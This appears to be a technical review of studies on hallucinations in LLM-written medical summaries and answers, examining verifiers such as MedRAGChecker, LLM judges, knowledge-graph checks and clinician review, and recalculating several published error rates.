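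In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026) checked every claim in a summary instead of a fixed list. Ten models, from GPT-4o down to the very small Llama 3.2 1B, summarised abstracts about prostate cancer. Five LLM judges voted on each claim, which counted as a hallucination if at least three found no support for it in the abstract. By this measure, 9.6% of claims were hallucinations.

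Human experts reviewed a sample of 631 claims. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.67 between the panel of judges and the panel of experts, but only 0.43 among the experts. The 0.67 is somewhat optimistic because it is the highest value among several voting rules, from a rule that accepted a claim only if four of the five judges did. Under that stricter rule, the share of hallucinations would be at least 9.6% and probably higher.

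The judges also assessed 3,228 claims that GPT-4o had altered. They marked most of the outright contradictions as hallucinations but were more lenient with subtle changes. Several of the researchers worked for the drug company Pfizer, but the finding about subtle changes does not make the method look good.

Stenzl and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 40.6% for plain-language summaries by people, but comparing this with the models' far lower rate is unfair to the human writers. They had summarised different papers for a lay audience, and the judges checked their claims only against the title and abstract. A true explanation that came from the full article or from general knowledge would count as a hallucination.

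The low rates in these two studies are less at odds with Williams's grades than they seem. If 9.6% of claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, the chance that a summary with ten claims contains at least one is

1 − 0.904¹⁰ ≈ 0.64

Errors tend to cluster in the same summaries, so the real share would probably be lower. Still, an error rate that looks low per claim can mean that a large share of summaries contain an error.

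### Answers that reverse the evidence

Many people ask a model a medical question and let it find the evidence, rather than giving it a trial to summarise. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems this way in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, using 268 questions from recent Cochrane reviews. In the main test, a filter kept the systems from reading the review that contained the answer. An LLM judge then compared each claim in the systems' answers with that review.

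Between 44.8% and 84.0% of the answers contradicted the review at least once, depending on the system and its access to the web. These shares are high partly because the answers were long. GPT-5.1's answers contained about 53 claims each, and only 4.5% of those claims contradicted the review when the filter was on.

The researchers read 30 answers to see what had gone wrong. Some reversed the direction of an effect. OpenAI's o3-deep-research wrote that large trials of early open surgery for bleeding in the brain had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery, while the review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve both. Others misstated how certain the evidence was. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" shows the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, prevents heart disease, but the review rated the certainty of that evidence as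 low to very low.

The surgery example may not be a relational error. The answer named two trials and may have described them correctly, while the review covered more kinds of surgery. A verifier with the reports of those two trials could rightly accept the sentence. The contradiction rates measure disagreement with an expert review, which can come from choosing the wrong studies or misreading the right ones.

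Misreading seems to be the more common problem, based on a smaller analysis of the logs of 20 runs. The researchers found errors in combining the evidence in 18 runs and errors in finding or choosing sources in 6. In some runs, a system retrieved the review itself but still reported "very uncertain" evidence as showing that the treatment worked.

The judge also made mistakes. According to one answer, antibiotics do not meaningfully shorten the longer-term symptoms of children with certain respiratory infections. Two doctors found this supported by the review, which reported no benefit for the "persistence of symptoms". The judge rejected it because the names of the illness and the outcome did not match exactly. Williams's NLI model may have marked down correct paraphrases too, but this judge at least gave reasons that a doctor could check.

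Newer models score higher. GPT-6.1 Sol reached an F1 of 0.411 with the filter on, compared with 0.337 for the best of the original eight systems. This F1 combines the share of an answer's claims that the review supports with the share of the review's conclusions that the answer covers.

### When the abstract itself misleads

A faithful summary can still misrepresent a trial if the abstract does. Researchers often use "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 30 abstracts with spin from cancer trials that had found no significant difference in their main outcomes. They also used a version of each abstract that other researchers had rewritten without spin.

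One abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective as" comparator B, with results "slightly favoring" A. The hazard ratio for disease progression was 0.92 (a value below 1 favours A), but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14. The trial had therefore not shown that A was better, and the rewritten version states this directly.

The researchers asked 22 models to rate the benefit of each treatment from 0 to 10. Spin raised every model's ratings by more than 0.71 points, the increase an earlier study had found among doctors and cancer researchers.

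The effect carried over into plain-language summaries. Three models rated the treatments from these summaries, and their average ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin. These models respond strongly to spin, so patients might react less.

A shared-evidence check would pass a summary that repeats "at least as effective", because the abstract contains that claim. An independent-source check against the registered results could catch the problem if the verifier can interpret the interval. Asking a model to look for spin can also work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts as having spin or not, but when spin was present, its ratings of the treatments still rose more than the human experts' did.

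## Drug claims that match the retrieved text and are still unsafe

A verifier that reads only the retrieved passages will accept a dangerous drug claim if the passages support it. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) adds a medical knowledge graph to an NLI check to try to catch such claims. Its main example is "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections." The claim is false because aspirin can help bring on Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness, in these children. The NLI check gave the claim a 0.93 probability of entailment, and the graph check gave it 0.05. The combined score of 0.18 was low enough to reject the claim.

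### How the two scores combine

MedRAGChecker works in four steps:

1. A small language model splits the answer into claims, each written as a triple.
2. Three small medical language models compare each claim with the retrieved passages. Their weighted vote gives p, the probability that the passages entail the claim.
3. A program looks up the triple's subject and object in the graph and computes a plausibility score s between 0 and 1. If it can't find them, the system uses p alone.
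4. If p and s strongly conflict, the system combines them into a final score P.

The combination is a weighted sum of log-odds:

logit(P) = β × logit(p) + (1 − β) × logit(s), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Log-odds are zero for a probability of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. The weight β sets how much the NLI check counts. The aspirin example does not state β, but the three scores determine it. Their log-odds are 2.587 for 0.93, −2.944 for 0.05 and −1.516 for 0.18, so:

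2.587β − 2.944(1 − β) = −1.516

β = 1.428 / 5.531 ≈ 0.26

The graph therefore had almost three quarters of the weight. But Ji and colleagues recommend a β of 0.7 for new data, which gives the NLI check most of the weight. The aspirin claim would then have log-odds of 0.7 × 2.587 − 0.3 × 2.944 = 0.928, or a score of 0.72, so the verifier would accept it at the recommended cut-off of 0.5. The recommended settings also rescale the graph scores, which could lower the claim's graph score, but the verifier would reject the claim only if that score fell below about 0.002.

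The system combines the scores only if p is above 0.7 and s is below 0.3. Ji and colleagues call this rule selective gating. It applied to about 12.3% of the claims that the program could link to the graph. These constructed cases, apart from the aspirin claim in the first row, show its effect with a β of 0.26:

| NLI score p | Graph score s | Final score without the gate | Final score with the gate |
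|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The gate stops a middling graph score from counting against a well-supported claim, as in the second row. It also stops a claim that the passages don't support from passing because of its graph score. In a less welcome result, the claim in the third row passes even though it has weaker support from the text than the aspirin claim and the same low graph score.

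### Whether the text supports the claim and whether it is true

The aspirin example combines two questions that can have different answers: whether the passages support the claim, and whether the claim is true. Ji and colleagues attribute the 0.93 to the passages not mentioning Reye's syndrome. But a missing warning is not evidence of safety. They instructed GPT-4.1, which labelled the training data, to choose "neutral" when the evidence is missing. Unless a passage states that aspirin is safe for these children, the NLI check is wrong on both questions.

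In a second version of the example, in an appendix, the claim is that aspirin is recommended to treat fever in children with viral infections. The retrieved snippet does mention Reye's syndrome and the advice to avoid aspirin. The claim reverses this advice, which makes it a relational error, but the NLI score is again 0.93.

| What the passages contain | Correct NLI label | What could catch the false claim |
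|---|---|---|
| A statement that aspirin is safe for these children | Entailed | Only an independent source |
| Aspirin's effect on fever, with nothing on its safety in children | Neutral | A better reading of the passages |
| A warning to avoid aspirin | Contradicted | A better reading of the passages |

As an independent source, the graph could help in all three cases, but it is necessary only in the first. Developers can't distinguish the first case from the other two using a single combined score. They would need to fix the retriever or its documents in the first case, and the model that wrote the answer in the other two.

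### Tests of the text check

Ji and colleagues tested the system on answers to four sets of medical questions: PubMedQA, drawn from research abstracts, and MedQuAD, LiveQA and MedRedQA, which contain consumer health questions. The answers were written by three medical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Med-Qwen2-7B, Med42-Llama3-8B and Meditron3-8B. The same models, after further training, also served as the NLI check.

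Together they matched GPT-4.1's labels for 87.4% of claims. Most of this accuracy came from neutral claims, where F1 was 95.0, compared with 52.8 for entailed claims and 41.3 for contradicted ones. If precision and recall on contradicted claims were equal, the check would have missed almost 59% of them.

Even these scores measure agreement with another model, not with doctors. When GPT-4o labelled the same claims, it agreed with GPT-4.1 on 96.2% of those from PubMedQA but only 32.1% of those from MedRedQA, which collects questions from Reddit. The small models' advantage was price, at $0.0004 per claim compared with $0.02 for GPT-4.1.

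### How a missing fact becomes a contradiction

Ji and colleagues found that DRKG, a graph built to find new uses for existing drugs, covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims, while BioPortal, which joins many medical vocabularies, covered 94.2%. In one of their examples, DRKG lacked the pair needed to check a true claim about ibuprofen's effects on the stomach and gut, and the claim was labeled as contradicted. With BioPortal, it was labeled as entailed.

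The way the system scores DRKG triples helps to explain such errors. A method called TransE represents each entity and relation as a vector, arranged so that subject plus relation lands near the object when the triple is true. The plausibility score is

plausibility = σ(−‖subject + relation − object‖)

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability and the double bars measure distance. The distance can't be negative, so even a perfect match scores only 0.5, and any distance above about 0.85 gives a score below 0.3. The system mixes this with a score for how well the names match, which can raise the result. Still, a low score may only mean that the graph has little information about the pair. The gate offers no protection when the passages clearly support a true claim, because a high NLI score and a low graph score are exactly what activates it.

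The table gives the percentage of claims that the system labelled contradicted when the small models did the NLI check. The averages are calculated from the three rows.

| Model that wrote the answers | NLI only | With DRKG | With BioPortal, no gate | With BioPortal and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7 | 10.4 | 20.8 | 9.1 |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 22.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 14.6 | 27.3 | 15.7 | 13.5 |
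| Average | 19.9 | 21.1 | 20.4 | 15.0 |

DRKG nearly doubled the contradictions for Meditron3-8B but halved them for Med-Qwen2-7B. Ji and colleagues attribute the increase to gaps in DRKG. They also report that the difference in coverage changed the overall rate from 34.2% with DRKG to 25.2% with BioPortal. The 34.2% matches the published results only if the average includes a fourth model, PMC-LLaMA-13B, which they excluded from the main comparison because its answers yielded too few usable claims. For the three main models, the averages without the gate are 21.1% with DRKG and 20.4% with BioPortal. The two graphs also use different scoring methods, so coverage may not explain even this small difference.

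It is also hard to tell whether the lower contradiction rates with the gate are an improvement. Only the verifier changed, so it could be raising fewer false alarms or missing more errors. The gate alone cannot have produced the lower rates, because it can only reduce a claim's score, yet the share of Med-Qwen2-7B's claims labelled entailed rose from 62.3% to 69.6%. Something else, perhaps the cut-off, must have differed between the two settings.

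Even when DRKG covers a claim, the program may look it up incorrectly. Human annotators checked 100 claims that the program had linked to DRKG and found the right subject in 78%, the right object in 76% and the right relation in 89.2%, so at most 76% can have had all three parts right.

BioPortal's scoring may be especially prone to missing relational errors. It gives a direct link between two entities a score of 0.9, and the paper's examples of direct links include both "indication" (a reason to use a drug) and "contraindication" (a reason to avoid it). Unless the program also compares the link with the wording of the claim, a recorded contraindication would count as support for a claim that the drug is safe.

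### Agreement with people on changed verdicts

To test whether the graph improved the results, Ji and colleagues had two annotators label 86 claims whose verdicts changed when the graph was added. They report that agreement with the human labels rose from 63.4% with NLI alone to 69.8% with the graph.

These two percentages can't both describe changed verdicts. When two verdicts on a claim differ, at most one can match the human label, so the two rates could add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to 133.2%. In at least 33.2% of the cases, both methods must have given the same correct verdict, so the graph did not change the verdict. The gain of 6.4 points would also amount to only five or six of the 86 claims, and Ji and colleagues treat it as descriptive.

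A more basic problem for drug safety is that the study's annotators had to judge each claim only by the retrieved passages. If a passage wrongly stated that aspirin was safe for these children, the annotators had to label the claim entailed, and rejecting it would count as an error. The study therefore measures whether the graph helps the system read the passages, not whether it makes the accepted claims safer. An earlier version of the paper gives the same two percentages for a system that used DRKG without the gate, so those figures are not evidence that the gate helps.

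### What a triple leaves out

A correct triple can still be a poor summary of medical advice. According to Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, children under 16 should not take aspirin unless a doctor advises it, but doctors often advise it despite the small risk of Reye's syndrome. *Causes*, a web page from the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, describes the cause of the syndrome as unknown. Studies suggest that aspirin can trigger it together with other factors, such as a viral infection, but have not proved that aspirin is the only cause.

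The first two rows of the table shorten this advice into triples, and the other two are constructed.

| What is lost | Full statement | Triple |
|---|---|---|
| Age and exception | Children under 16 should not take aspirin unless a doctor advises it | aspirin, contraindicated in, children |
| Certainty | Studies suggest that aspirin can help bring on Reye's syndrome | aspirin, causes, Reye's syndrome |
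| Dose | The drug relieves pain at 10 mg but not at 2 mg | drug, relieves, pain |
| Comparator | The drug cut relapses by 30% against placebo and by 5% against the older drug | drug, reduces, relapses |

A verifier using the first triple would reject the correct statement that a doctor may prescribe aspirin for a child. A verifier using the third could accept a claim that 2 mg relieves pain.

Ji and colleagues tell the model that extracts the claims to keep uncertainty and conditions in the relation, for example "may cause" or "reduces X when". But for DRKG, the next step maps these phrases to fixed relations such as "causes" or "treats", and the graph stores little beyond the type of relation, so the lookup loses the uncertainty and conditions.

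Some newer graphs store more than bare triples. *LingShu* (2026), which presents a graph of traditional Chinese and modern medicine, notes that triples are often inadequate when a relation depends on a source, a time, a confidence level or a condition. *ChronoMedKG* (2026) attaches the type of study, a credibility score and the age at which a disease begins to each triple. The age of onset would not settle the aspirin question, though, because that depends on the age at which a drug is safe.

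*Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) adds a list of conditions to each triple in a knowledge graph. Lisinopril, for example, is a common first choice for high blood pressure, but patients with narrowed arteries to both kidneys should not take it. The graph stores this exception with the link between the drug and the disease. A language model compares every condition with the question and marks it true, false or unknown. The system ignores any link with a false condition, so for a patient with this narrowing it drops lisinopril and keeps amlodipine, another blood pressure drug.

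On 100 questions in which a patient's condition changes the right answer, GPT-5.2 gave exactly the right answer 82% of the time with this method. It scored 57% when the system built the same graph but ignored the conditions, and the best competing method scored 62%. The gain depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52% with the method and 50% with step-by-step reasoning alone.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions and each system received the two articles it needed, so the test was easier than searching the medical literature. It also measured how well systems answer questions, not how well they verify answers. The method can still recommend a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy if the question doesn't mention that the patient is pregnant, because an unknown condition does not block a link.

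### Extracting relations to find the wrong predicate

The method that Hashemifar and colleagues published in June 2026 adds a triple check to NLI for errors of this kind. If a source states that drug A raises the level of drug B in the blood and an answer reverses the two, the triple "drug B, raises the level of, drug A" should conflict with the graph. The diagnosis follows fixed rules:

1. Extract triples from the answer and compare them with the graph. If they conflict, report a wrong predicate and stop.
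2. If an NLI model finds that the passages neither entail nor contradict the question, report insufficient evidence.
3. If the passages do not entail the answer, report a wrong response.
4. If the task is to label a claim as true or false and the label does not fit the passages, report a mismatch.
5. Otherwise, accept the answer.

When the system reports a problem, it chooses one repair, such as rewording the question, fetching more passages or reranking them, and then answers again. It learns which repairs work from how reliable the new answers are and how much time and memory each repair uses.

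Hashemifar and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, not medicine. GPT-4o-mini labelled claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and answered questions from HotpotQA that required facts from more than one passage. To choose a repair, they tried LinUCB, which takes the diagnosis into account, and Thompson sampling, which by their description does not.

| Method | FEVER, accuracy | HotpotQA, exact match | HotpotQA, seconds per answer |
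|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 56.3% | 36.2% | 1.52 |
| Always fetching 20 passages | 61.8% | 40.6% | 1.52 |
| Diagnosis and repair, LinUCB | 60.8% | 39.8% | 3.41 |
| Diagnosis and repair, Thompson sampling | 61.5% | 40.4% | 2.37 |

Both versions beat plain RAG, but fetching more passages did slightly better on both tests and took less time on HotpotQA. Ignoring the diagnosis when choosing the repair also worked slightly better than using it.

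The researchers did not run the system without the triple check, so its contribution to these scores is unknown. Their counts of the conflicts it found suggest a small one. It found none on FEVER. On HotpotQA, with LinUCB, it flagged 16 of 301 wrong answers (5.3%) and 9 of 199 correct ones (4.5%), which is hardly better than flagging at random. The counts add up to the final scores, so they probably describe answers after the repair step, which may already have removed some conflicts.

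Agreement with the graph was more informative. Of the 145 HotpotQA answers whose triples matched the graph, 55% were correct, compared with 33% of the 330 for which the graph had no matching information. But this second group made up two thirds of the HotpotQA answers and 80% of the FEVER answers.

Triples also performed poorly in a medical test with planted errors. *MedHal-Loc* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) put one error into each of 300 medical statements and measured whether the unit of text a detector rated most suspicious contained it. The team's own earlier detector, which splits text into triples, succeeded for 39.3% of the statements, while picking one of its triples at random would have succeeded for 36.0%. When the error was a wrong relation, the detector produced a triple that covered it only 44% of the time. For example, it had no usable triple for "protective against their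 growth", so it could not mark that phrase as wrong.

Running the same kind of NLI model on each clause instead found the error in 62.0% of the statements, while picking a clause at random found it in 41.7%. The triple detector still ranked second of five at deciding whether a whole answer contained an error, with an F1 of 0.609. It might correctly warn a doctor that an answer contains an error but give a triple that points to the wrong part.

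## Wrong side, wrong vessel, wrong term: summaries of patient records

The evidence for which artery a clot blocked is in the patient's own record, not in a knowledge graph of general facts such as the dangers of aspirin. In that record, "left", "right" and the names of arteries recur in different roles. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, tested how well small models keep these apart when summarising reports of stroke treatment. The four best models hallucinated in 23% to 25% of their summaries, and about half of their errors were naming the wrong side.

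### Wrong sides in stroke reports

The reports came from the Charité hospital in Berlin and describe mechanical thrombectomy, in which a doctor threads a catheter into a blocked brain artery and pulls out the clot. Each has a detailed findings section and a short conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned seven open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,900 reports, then had them write conclusions for 100 others from the findings alone. A radiology resident compared the conclusions from the four best models with the findings and consulted a senior neuroradiologist about discrepancies.

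The paper reports that 44.74% of all hallucinations gave the wrong side and 30.70% the wrong vessel. These are shares of errors, not of summaries, and they are calculated from a total of 114, which seems too high. The counts for the paper's six types of error add up to 100. The total reaches 114 only if the seven summaries with two errors each are added twice more, once as a group and once by combination of errors.

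| Error | Count | Published share | Share of 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong side | 51 | 44.74% | 51% |
| Wrong vessel | 35 | 30.70% | 35% |
| Wrong number of passes | 5 | 4.39% | 5% |
| Other | 9 | 7.89% | 9% |

About one in eight summaries (51 of 400) had the wrong side. But many left the side out, and of the roughly 240 that included it, 61 (about a quarter) did not have it completely right.

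The hallucination rate also omits most mistakes about the number of passes, or attempts needed to pull out the clot. The models gave a number of passes in 176 summaries, and 82 of those numbers were not completely correct, but only a handful counted as hallucinations. The reports did not always state the number, so the models often had to infer it.

A constructed example shows why a wrong side is usually a relational error. Suppose the findings read:

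> Access through the right groin. Clot in the left middle cerebral artery, open again after two passes.

And suppose the summary reads:

> Right middle cerebral artery open again after two passes.

Every word of the summary appears in the findings, but "right" describes the groin there. A program that matches terms would pass the summary. Checking it against a medical reference work would not reveal the error, because a clot can block either artery.

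Eminovic and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The reports often repeat sides and vessel names, and arteries have many segments with short labels such as M1, A1 and P2, which the models combine incorrectly. Some errors were inventions, though, as when Mistral-7B described an artery and a segment that the findings never mentioned. Eminovic and colleagues did not count how many errors reused terms from the report, so the share of relational errors is unknown.

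The automatic scores did not reveal any of these errors. Most of the models scored 0.81 or 0.82 on BERTScore, which measures how close a summary is in meaning to the doctor's conclusion. In one case, the doctor mentioned bleeding during the procedure, but the models wrote that there had been no complications.

These results provide little evidence about large models. The researchers compressed the models to run on modest hardware, and all the reports came from one hospital.

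### LLM judges compared with radiologists

An LLM judge could in principle compare each side and date with the record. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) tested six open judges with 20 to 33 billion parameters on 180 summaries. Six other set-ups of open models had written these from the Russian-language records of 30 patients, for radiologists about to read an abdominal scan. Groups of three radiologists agreed on a verdict for each summary before the judges assessed it.

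For hallucinations, agreement between judges and radiologists ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. The statistic is Kendall's W, which is 1 when raters rank everything in the same order. It is easy to misread, because 0 does not mean chance agreement. For two raters and no ties,

W = (ρ + 1) / 2

where ρ is their rank correlation, so unrelated ratings give a W of 0.5. If the researchers compared the radiologists' joint verdict with one judge at a time, as their description suggests, their results correspond to correlations between −0.26 and 0.10, or practically no agreement. That reading may be too harsh. Yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties, which lower W unless the calculation corrects for them, and the paper does not specify whether it did.

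A more detailed prompt raised agreement for three judges and lowered it for the other three. The judges did less poorly on whether a summary was relevant to the radiologist's task, where the best one reached 0.76.

The paper's examples include errors in both directions:

- **Missed error.** The record described a heavy smoker with chronic bronchitis. The summary added that he abused alcohol, and the judge found nothing unsupported.
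- **False alarm.** The summary correctly reported a chest X-ray from April 4, 2025. The judge objected that the record contained only an X-ray from May 5, 2021.
- **Correct flag.** The patient had come in with abdominal pain, but the summary listed shortness of breath, cough and fever. The researchers traced these complaints to a Covid infection the year before.

The missed error was invented information, the kind of error that judges had caught most reliably in news summaries. The false alarm was close to a relational error, because the judge tied the examination to the wrong date. Borisov and colleagues advise against using such judges to search for hallucinations in difficult medical text.

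The study is less useful for measuring how often summaries contain errors. On its stated scale, 1 means that a summary contains a hallucination, and the six models' averages ranged from 0.60 to 0.90. But Llama-3.3-70B, which the radiologists rated best for relevance and structure, had the highest average, and the model they rated worst had the lowest. The scale may have been reversed in the results, which would make the hallucination rates 10% to 40%.

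### Removing facts from the source

In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) created errors by changing the source and leaving the summary as it was. They started with conversations between doctors and patients and the accompanying clinical notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each note into single facts and rewrote the conversation without some of them. For example, a note might record knee pain that the new conversation no longer mentioned. Medical scribes checked the 570 rewritten conversations and corrected 428 lines.

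A good detector's score should change steadily as more facts are removed. The researchers measured this by the correlation between the score and the number of removed facts, ignoring its sign. They then repeated the test on summaries written by four language models, using naturally occurring errors that scribes had marked.

| Detector | Removed facts | Natural errors | Serious natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
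| FENICE (splits the summary into claims and applies NLI) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| SummaC | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| One prompt asking an LLM to count errors | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Lists of facts compared by an LLM | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Lists of facts compared by embeddings | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

FENICE was the best detector of removed facts but nearly useless on natural errors. BN and colleagues attribute this to natural errors being subtler than the large changes in the rewritten conversations. The type of error probably matters too. When every mention of knee pain is removed, nothing in the source resembles the claim, so a detector only has to detect that the fact is missing. The natural errors included misunderstandings and inferences, for which the source does contain something similar. For example, a summary might say "right knee pain" when the patient has pain in the left knee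 and an old injury to the right one. Two places in the source partly support this error, which removing facts never creates.

The two methods that performed well extract one list of facts from the conversation and another from the summary, then look for summary facts with no match in the conversation list. Comparing the summary's facts with the full conversation performed worse, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.16 for the version that used an LLM. The researchers suggest that short lists make inconsistencies easier to see.

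A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation, so even the better methods leave most of it unexplained. The correlation also measures only whether a detector's error count rises with the true count, not whether the detector found the right errors. The embedding version treats two facts as a match when their similarity reaches 0.75, so it could easily match "left knee pain" with "right knee pain".

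What counts as an error is also open to dispute. The scribes' total included inferences, and *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that medical inference is not the same as fabrication. For example, when a patient describes certain symptoms, a doctor may write down the condition they indicate. A detector that accepts this inference would score lower under a strict standard that counts it as an error.

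### One medical term in place of another

A note can also use the wrong term, such as "atrial flutter" for "atrial fibrillation", which is a different disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The sentence is still fluent and plausible. The mistake is a relational error if both terms occur in the record, for instance because the patient had one condition earlier and has the other now. Otherwise it is a wrong value.

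You, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEmed*, present a verifier that looks for such substitutions without seeing the patient's record. It receives only the finished note and checks it against general medical knowledge:

1. A language model breaks the note into three to five search queries.
2. Two "experts", both language models, analyse the note. One receives passages from the Mayo Clinic's website and the other from WebMD. They must presume that the note is correct unless they find a clear error.
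3. If the experts disagree, each answers the other's argument.
4. A judge decides from the arguments and passages from both websites, without reading the note.
5. Fixed rules withdraw weak accusations, such as those for which neither expert named both a wrong term and its replacement.

The test set contained 597 notes, and medical experts had inserted an error into 311 of them. The errors concerned diagnoses, treatments, drugs, patient management and the organism causing an infection. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when the prompt included a few worked examples. The last row is calculated from the number of faulty notes.

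| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with Mayo Clinic passages | 57.3% | 73.7% | 28.0% | 40.6% |
| Debate without passages | 55.9% | 55.4% | 80.2% | 65.6% |
| BLUEmed | 69.1% | 73.3% | 63.9% | 68.3% |
| Flag every note | 52.1% | 52.1% | 100% | 68.5% |

Combining debate and retrieval helped. The experts flagged most notes when they had no retrieved passages, and a single model working without debate missed most errors. But BLUEmed's F1 is no better than that of a program that flags every note, and its accuracy is only 17 points higher. It missed about 112 of the 311 faulty notes and wrongly flagged about 72 of the 286 correct ones.

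Accuracy fell to 61.5% when GPT-5.2, a newer model, replaced GPT-4o. This is weak evidence about GPT-5.2 itself, because prompts and rules that suit one model can lower another's accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 69.2% without worked examples and 53.9% with them. Each note took four to six model calls and cost about $0.04 with GPT-4o.

BLUEmed can question a mistake that was already in the record, which a verifier that reads only the source would accept. But it can miss errors about a particular patient, because no medical website can show whether a surgeon operated on the left knee or the right. You et al. see its current role as flagging notes for a clinician to review.

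### How often summaries of records are wrong

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest widely quoted error rate. Two doctors reviewed each of 450 notes, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences (1.47%). They classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

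The rate looks less reassuring per note, since the 84 major hallucinations amount to about one for every five notes. Invented content was the largest group, with 82 sentences. The other 109 sentences negated a relevant fact, mixed up unrelated topics or supplied a cause that nobody had stated, and many of these errors are probably relational.

GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the notes, and doctors wrote one set for comparison. The notes were based on transcripts of consultations, mostly mock consultations in primary care, rather than on hospital records. The 1.47% figure also combines results from 18 very different set-ups. One of them, in which the model extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinated sentences. A similar prompt without the extra step produced 9. A list of separate facts may lose the links between them, but the researchers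 did not test that explanation. Their two best set-ups produced one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes, but the one with a single major hallucination also made ten major omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which had used some of the tested prompts in its product.

A much higher figure comes from a tool in hospital use. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on a summariser built into the record system of Epic, a large hospital software supplier. The tool wrote 706 summaries in a group of seven hospitals. An automated detector split 671 of them into 40,452 individual facts and flagged 11.79% as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

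That rate depends on the detector's accuracy. The researchers validated it on five summaries containing 295 facts, where it agreed with physicians on all but nine (96.95% agreement). If it erred equally often on the other summaries, the true rate could range from about 8.7%, if every error was a false alarm, to about 14.8%, if every error was a miss. Five summaries are too few to rule out a wider range. Yesil Science describes the flagged facts as fabricated, but a detector of unsupported facts would also flag a real finding listed under the wrong date.

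The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes, though much of the rest may have been repetitive or irrelevant. A summary can match the notes the tool used and still be wrong about the patient, for example if an unused note revised the diagnosis. A verifier that checks the summary against only those same notes would miss the error.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting relational errors separately. Emergency doctors compared 100 GPT-4 summaries with the original notes. They recorded an "inaccuracy" when the correct value was in the note and a "hallucination" when it was not. Inaccuracies occurred in 10% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and omissions of relevant information in 47%.

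Several of the ten inaccuracies were clearly relational. One summary called a patient a former smoker, but the patient was a former drinker who had never smoked. Two presented an interim plan as the final one. Another said that a patient had received a painkiller that a doctor had ordered but nobody had given.

The 42% overstates how often GPT-4 would invent something in practice, because 15 of the 48 hallucinations filled gaps where the hospital had removed text to protect patients' identities. The older GPT-3.5 had inaccuracies in 36% of its summaries, and that rate fell sharply with GPT-4.

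The rates from these studies are not comparable, because each counts something different:

| Study | Writer | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, mainly | Sentences with a hallucination, found by doctors | 1.47% |
| Preprint described by Yesil Science | Epic's tool | Single facts flagged by a detector | 11.79% |
| Eminovic and colleagues | Four small open models | Summaries with a hallucination, found by radiologists | 23–25% |
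| Williams and colleagues | GPT-4 | Summaries with a hallucination, found by doctors | 42% |

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, states that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies on medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

### What clinicians catch on review

The doctors in these studies were looking for errors, but a doctor who reviews a draft at the end of a shift has less time and may trust a fluent text. NYU Langone Health in New York tested an AI tool in its record system on 100 general medicine admissions. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe this pilot. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, residents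 edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written summaries, but the more senior attending physicians flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

Fewer edits can mean that the draft was better or that the reader overlooked mistakes. The attending physicians' findings suggest that readers did overlook some, which is known as automation bias. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) also reports that human reviewers missed some AI errors before discharge papers reached patients.

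Relational errors are especially hard to catch this way. A reviewer may notice a disease the patient never had, but would recognize "right middle cerebral artery" as an error only by remembering the case or opening the report. In the survey that accompanied the Epic evaluation, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification.

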